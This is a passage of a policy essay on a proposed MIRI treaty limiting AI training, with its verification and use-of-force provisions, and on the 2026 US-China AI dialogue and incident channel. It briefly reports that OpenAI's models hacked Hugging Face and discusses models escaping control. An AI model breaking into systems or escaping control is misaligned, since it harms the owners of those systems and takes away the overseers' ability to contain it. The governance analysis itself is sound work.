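Their conclusion seems too strong for a simple limit on training. The MIRI draft applies the same limit to military and civilian runs, and inspectors can use power meters to help enforce it without reading anyone's code. But the objection applies to runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, for which the draft would require developers to show inspectors all their code and data.

Technology may reduce this conflict. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. For example, an owner could send its data to a sealed computer that both sides had checked, which would release only a pass or a fail. Britain's AI Security Institute has already tried a version of this in confidential safety tests with Anthropic. This is a modest start, though, because the tests were between a friendly government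 and a willing company rather than rival militaries.

A sealed computer can't keep the locations of data centres secret. The draft requires a register of every large cluster, updated every 90 days, with its location, number of chips and their serial numbers. The drafters see an advantage in concentrating chips because they are then "easier to surveil and disable if necessary". The RAND study of preventive attack instead recommended dispersing data centres. As with the Baruch Plan, an attacker could use the inspectors' list of sites to choose targets.

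Baker and colleagues note that, despite this danger, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The register would reveal little about the largest AI sites that satellites could not, but much more about small and military clusters. The draft allows lighter physical inspection of sensitive facilities to make the treaty easier to accept, but a military data centre is also a likely place for a government to keep a secret advisor.

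Vaynman and Volpe would instead have the leading states and companies form a "cartel" that requires military AI to carry recognisable markers, such as digital watermarks or distinct hardware. Markers could work for a drone or a missile, but they would do little about an advisor, because a general could ask a civilian system for a war plan. They also say that an agreement can work only if cheating would not bring a large advantage or one that stayed secret for long. A government that feared a superintelligent advisor would expect a cheating rival to gain a large advantage and keep it secret for a long time.

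### Permission to use force

Article XII of the draft lets a member state take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that anyone is building superintelligence or is about to start. These include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military attacks on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, the state should first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and must end when the threat does. The state must publish its reasons and may not annex territory or try to change the other country's government. Other members promise not to retaliate against measured actions.

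The drafters call such action pre-emptive self-defence, though much of it would be preventive. The article resembles MAIM, but its rules are written down and its trigger is clearer, because a limit on training is easier to define than a bid for dominance. David Abecassis, one of the drafters, thought the red line was MAIM's biggest problem.

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for stating the threat openly when many treaties leave it implicit. They think deterrence works better if everyone knows the consequences of cheating, including governments that wrongly expect to benefit from superintelligence. They also say written conditions make the use of force harder to abuse. Without Article XII, a frightened country might attack anyway, with no agreed limits on its actions.

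The threat can deter cheats only if they are likely to be caught. Suppose a secret advisor is worth 100 units to a cheat, who gets nothing from it if caught. With a 40% chance of detection, the punishment must do more than 150 units of harm to make cheating a loss on average. With an 80% chance, it need only do more than 25, and sanctions might be enough. Better verification would therefore reduce the need to threaten war.

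A country could attack on a pretext because it could judge the evidence itself and would not need the Executive Council's approval. The draft also says that unauthorised development above its limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. A company that trained a medical system above the limits without permission might therefore give a hostile government an excuse to attack. The council would review the attack afterwards, but its decisions require unanimity, so the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

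The drafters' precedents for force, such as the strikes on Iran's nuclear programme and the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998, involved countries without nuclear weapons. Neither China nor the United States seems likely to keep a promise not to retaliate if the other bombs its data centres. Article XII would therefore probably deter smaller countries better than it would deter China and the United States, whose rivalry matters most.

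The conditions still make the rule better than an unwritten threat, though the drafters could tighten them. They could forbid attacks until the accused country had refused a challenge inspection, and remove that country's veto over the inspection. An innocent country could then clear itself. The draft already requires access within 24 hours, so this need not cause much delay while an advisor is still in training. If the advisor had already been saved to a disk, the inspectors might find nothing and the accuser might not believe them.

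## What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have agreed to much less than the MIRI draft would require. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. They set up a dialogue about AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to American officials, they also agreed that people must take part in military decisions that use AI. None of this limits what either country can build, but it might help prevent an accidental war.

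### From Beijing to Washington

When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Four months later, the AI chips that Washington had licensed for sale to China still weren't being shipped.

On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York, according to a brief Xinhua report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

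China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, during the Biden administration. Linking AI to trade gives it regular attention from senior officials, but a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt talks about safety. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

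Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own list of results, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has AI in seventh place. It also includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

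The two governments described the September and November results differently:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Guardrails (Shenzhen) | Trump said both leaders wanted a minimum | Not mentioned |
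| Human control (Shenzhen) | People must take part in military decisions | AI must always remain under human control |

### What "super intelligence" means here

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The White House said both countries had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The Super Intelligence Dialogue is therefore about AI in general, not specifically systems that far exceed human ability, and a whole meeting could be about faked videos or customer service chatbots.

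The name is also a poor choice for talks meant to reassure a rival, because it could cause misunderstandings. When an American official says the country must stay ahead in super intelligence, Chinese officials have to work out whether this means selling better software or gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

### Bessent's aims for the dialogue

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to compare ways to test advanced models before release and keep people in command of them.

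Chinese commentators had more detailed goals. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the negotiators ran short of time in September and left specific questions for November. The account wanted the two sides to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to include, and what should happen to a side that failed to report one.

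As of mid-November, the White House had not defined what counts as an incident, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when it would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told him to ask the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). Gilad Abiri's Caixin essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still gave November as the date of the next session, with six days of the month left. The September texts don't specify who must take part,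 so the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen might count as the promised exchange, though it produced no published text on testing or incidents.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had talked about superintelligence and thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails". He said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

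The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xi had said much the same in Washington. The account does not mention guardrails or military AI. It does not contradict Trump, but he could cite little in it if China later denied agreeing to any guardrails.

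The evidence for a military agreement is a CNBC interview the next day, in which Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described the rule as covering only major military operations. Only the first version would require a person to approve each shot from a ship's missile defence, which may have to fire within seconds. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

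Xi and President Biden set a precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The version Bessent described is broader, but a military decision that uses AI is harder to define than a nuclear launch.

Either version would barely restrict a superintelligent advisor. A general who asked it for a war plan and then ordered the attack would comply fully. Human involvement can also be very brief. AI reportedly helped find roughly 1,000 targets in Iran in a day, and one officer checking them all in those 24 hours would have had less than 90 seconds for each.

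### Chips and the American lead

Trump had been reluctant to restrict AI. Before meeting Xi in September, he posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China wanted the same. He said he didn't want new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. BigGo Finance reported that even on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he said he would not allow strong regulation. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance".

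The American government also tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia. It already banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent access to them in other countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the new rule requires overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users. Sales of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing requirements. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the new rule as an interim final rule.

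Xi had made looser chip controls one of his main requests in September, so the timing was awkward. Bessent saw no conflict between competing over AI and agreeing to keep people involved in military decisions. He also told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

A larger American lead could make the race safer or more dangerous. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the restrictions raised the lead to 0.25 and enmity didn't change, the safety level would rise to 0.5 and the chance of disaster would fall to 50%. But if the restrictions also convinced China that the United States means to dominate it, and enmity rose to 0.8, the safety level would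 fall to about 0.31 and the chance of disaster would rise to 69%.

So the effect depends on whether Beijing sees the restrictions as a way to keep American chips out of Chinese weapons or as an attempt to keep China permanently behind. The dispute over distillation makes the second view more likely, because Washington is trying to close the other main route by which Chinese companies benefit from American AI. China may also depend less on these chips over time. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they are allowed to buy, as they tried to develop their own, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

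The rule might aid verification, since records of who rents computing power could help reveal a hidden training project. But only one government would receive these records, and a Chinese company named in them would be more likely to worry about sanctions than feel reassured.

### What an incident channel can do

OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, as Roytburg mentions. If they had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have suspected an American cyberattack. An incident channel would let Washington quickly explain what had happened.

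Suppose Beijing initially sees a 30% chance that the United States broke into the bank on purpose. Washington has an 80% chance of promptly reporting a real accident, and a 20% chance of lying about a deliberate break-in by reporting it as an accident. A prompt report should then lower Beijing's estimate to about 10%, which could prevent retaliation.

But if no report comes, Beijing's suspicion should rise to about 63%. Silence that would have meant little without a channel now starts to look like guilt, even if American officials haven't heard about the accident yet. This is a strong reason to define which incidents must be reported, and by when, before the channel is needed. If Washington thinks a break-in is too minor to report and Beijing disagrees, the channel could make a crisis worse.

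A government also has reasons not to report an escape. Telling a rival that an unreleased model has escaped reveals that the model exists and can escape. The report also helps only if the recipient believes it. If an aggressive government would claim an accident as often as an honest government would, Beijing's suspicion would stay at 30% after the report.

The channel might also complicate the sabotage on which MAIM depends. If a Chinese training run failed mysteriously, Beijing could ask whether the United States was responsible. If it was, Washington would have to confess or lie, and if Beijing later discovered the lie, it would have less reason to believe the next report of an accident. But a government that wanted its sabotage to serve as a warning could use the channel to explain what it objected to.

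The channel would help least with a superintelligent advisor. An advisor that only answers questions is unlikely to break into a bank by itself, so there would probably be no incident to report.

### Testing may help more than it appears to

Exchanging methods for testing models, seemingly the least ambitious of Bessent's aims, could make the race safer without increasing trust between the two countries. Suppose better tests let both teams in the race model reach any given level of safety with a fifth less delay. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's precautions would rise from 0.4 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 50%. This is an inference from a simple model, but the same reasoning applies whenever a faster test would let a worried company be more careful.

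A government might hold back its best tests if they revealed what its own models could do. Bessent also spoke of tests before release, and Abiri's essay proposes that the next round cover what developers must do before releasing a system. To cover an advisor that its owner kept private, the exchange would have to include tests during development and before internal use.

### The incentives to race or attack remain

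CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Their view seems fair for disputes that begin with an accident or a misunderstanding, but much less so for those that arise from the commitment problem.

In the two-state example, the fearful state's threshold for attacking would stay at 14% even if its rival reported every accident, shared its testing methods and had a person approve every military decision. The 2026 agreements require no deposit, set no published penalty for breaking them and give neither side a right to inspect the other's data centres.

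Washington and Beijing also began with an alert system, the step that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would put last. He told the UN Security Council in September that countries should start with small agreements that all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally create a global alert system. The alert system is probably the easiest step because neither government has to give anything up. But a ban on AI-designed biological weapons would require both to give up little, and it would give their officials something specific to learn to verify.

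Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks the two governments may prefer to start with easier subjects such as farm trade, because visible results there can build trust. That trust might take a long time to extend to AI. Agreeing on a written definition of an incident would test more directly whether the dialogue can produce anything, and would not require either country to slow its AI development.
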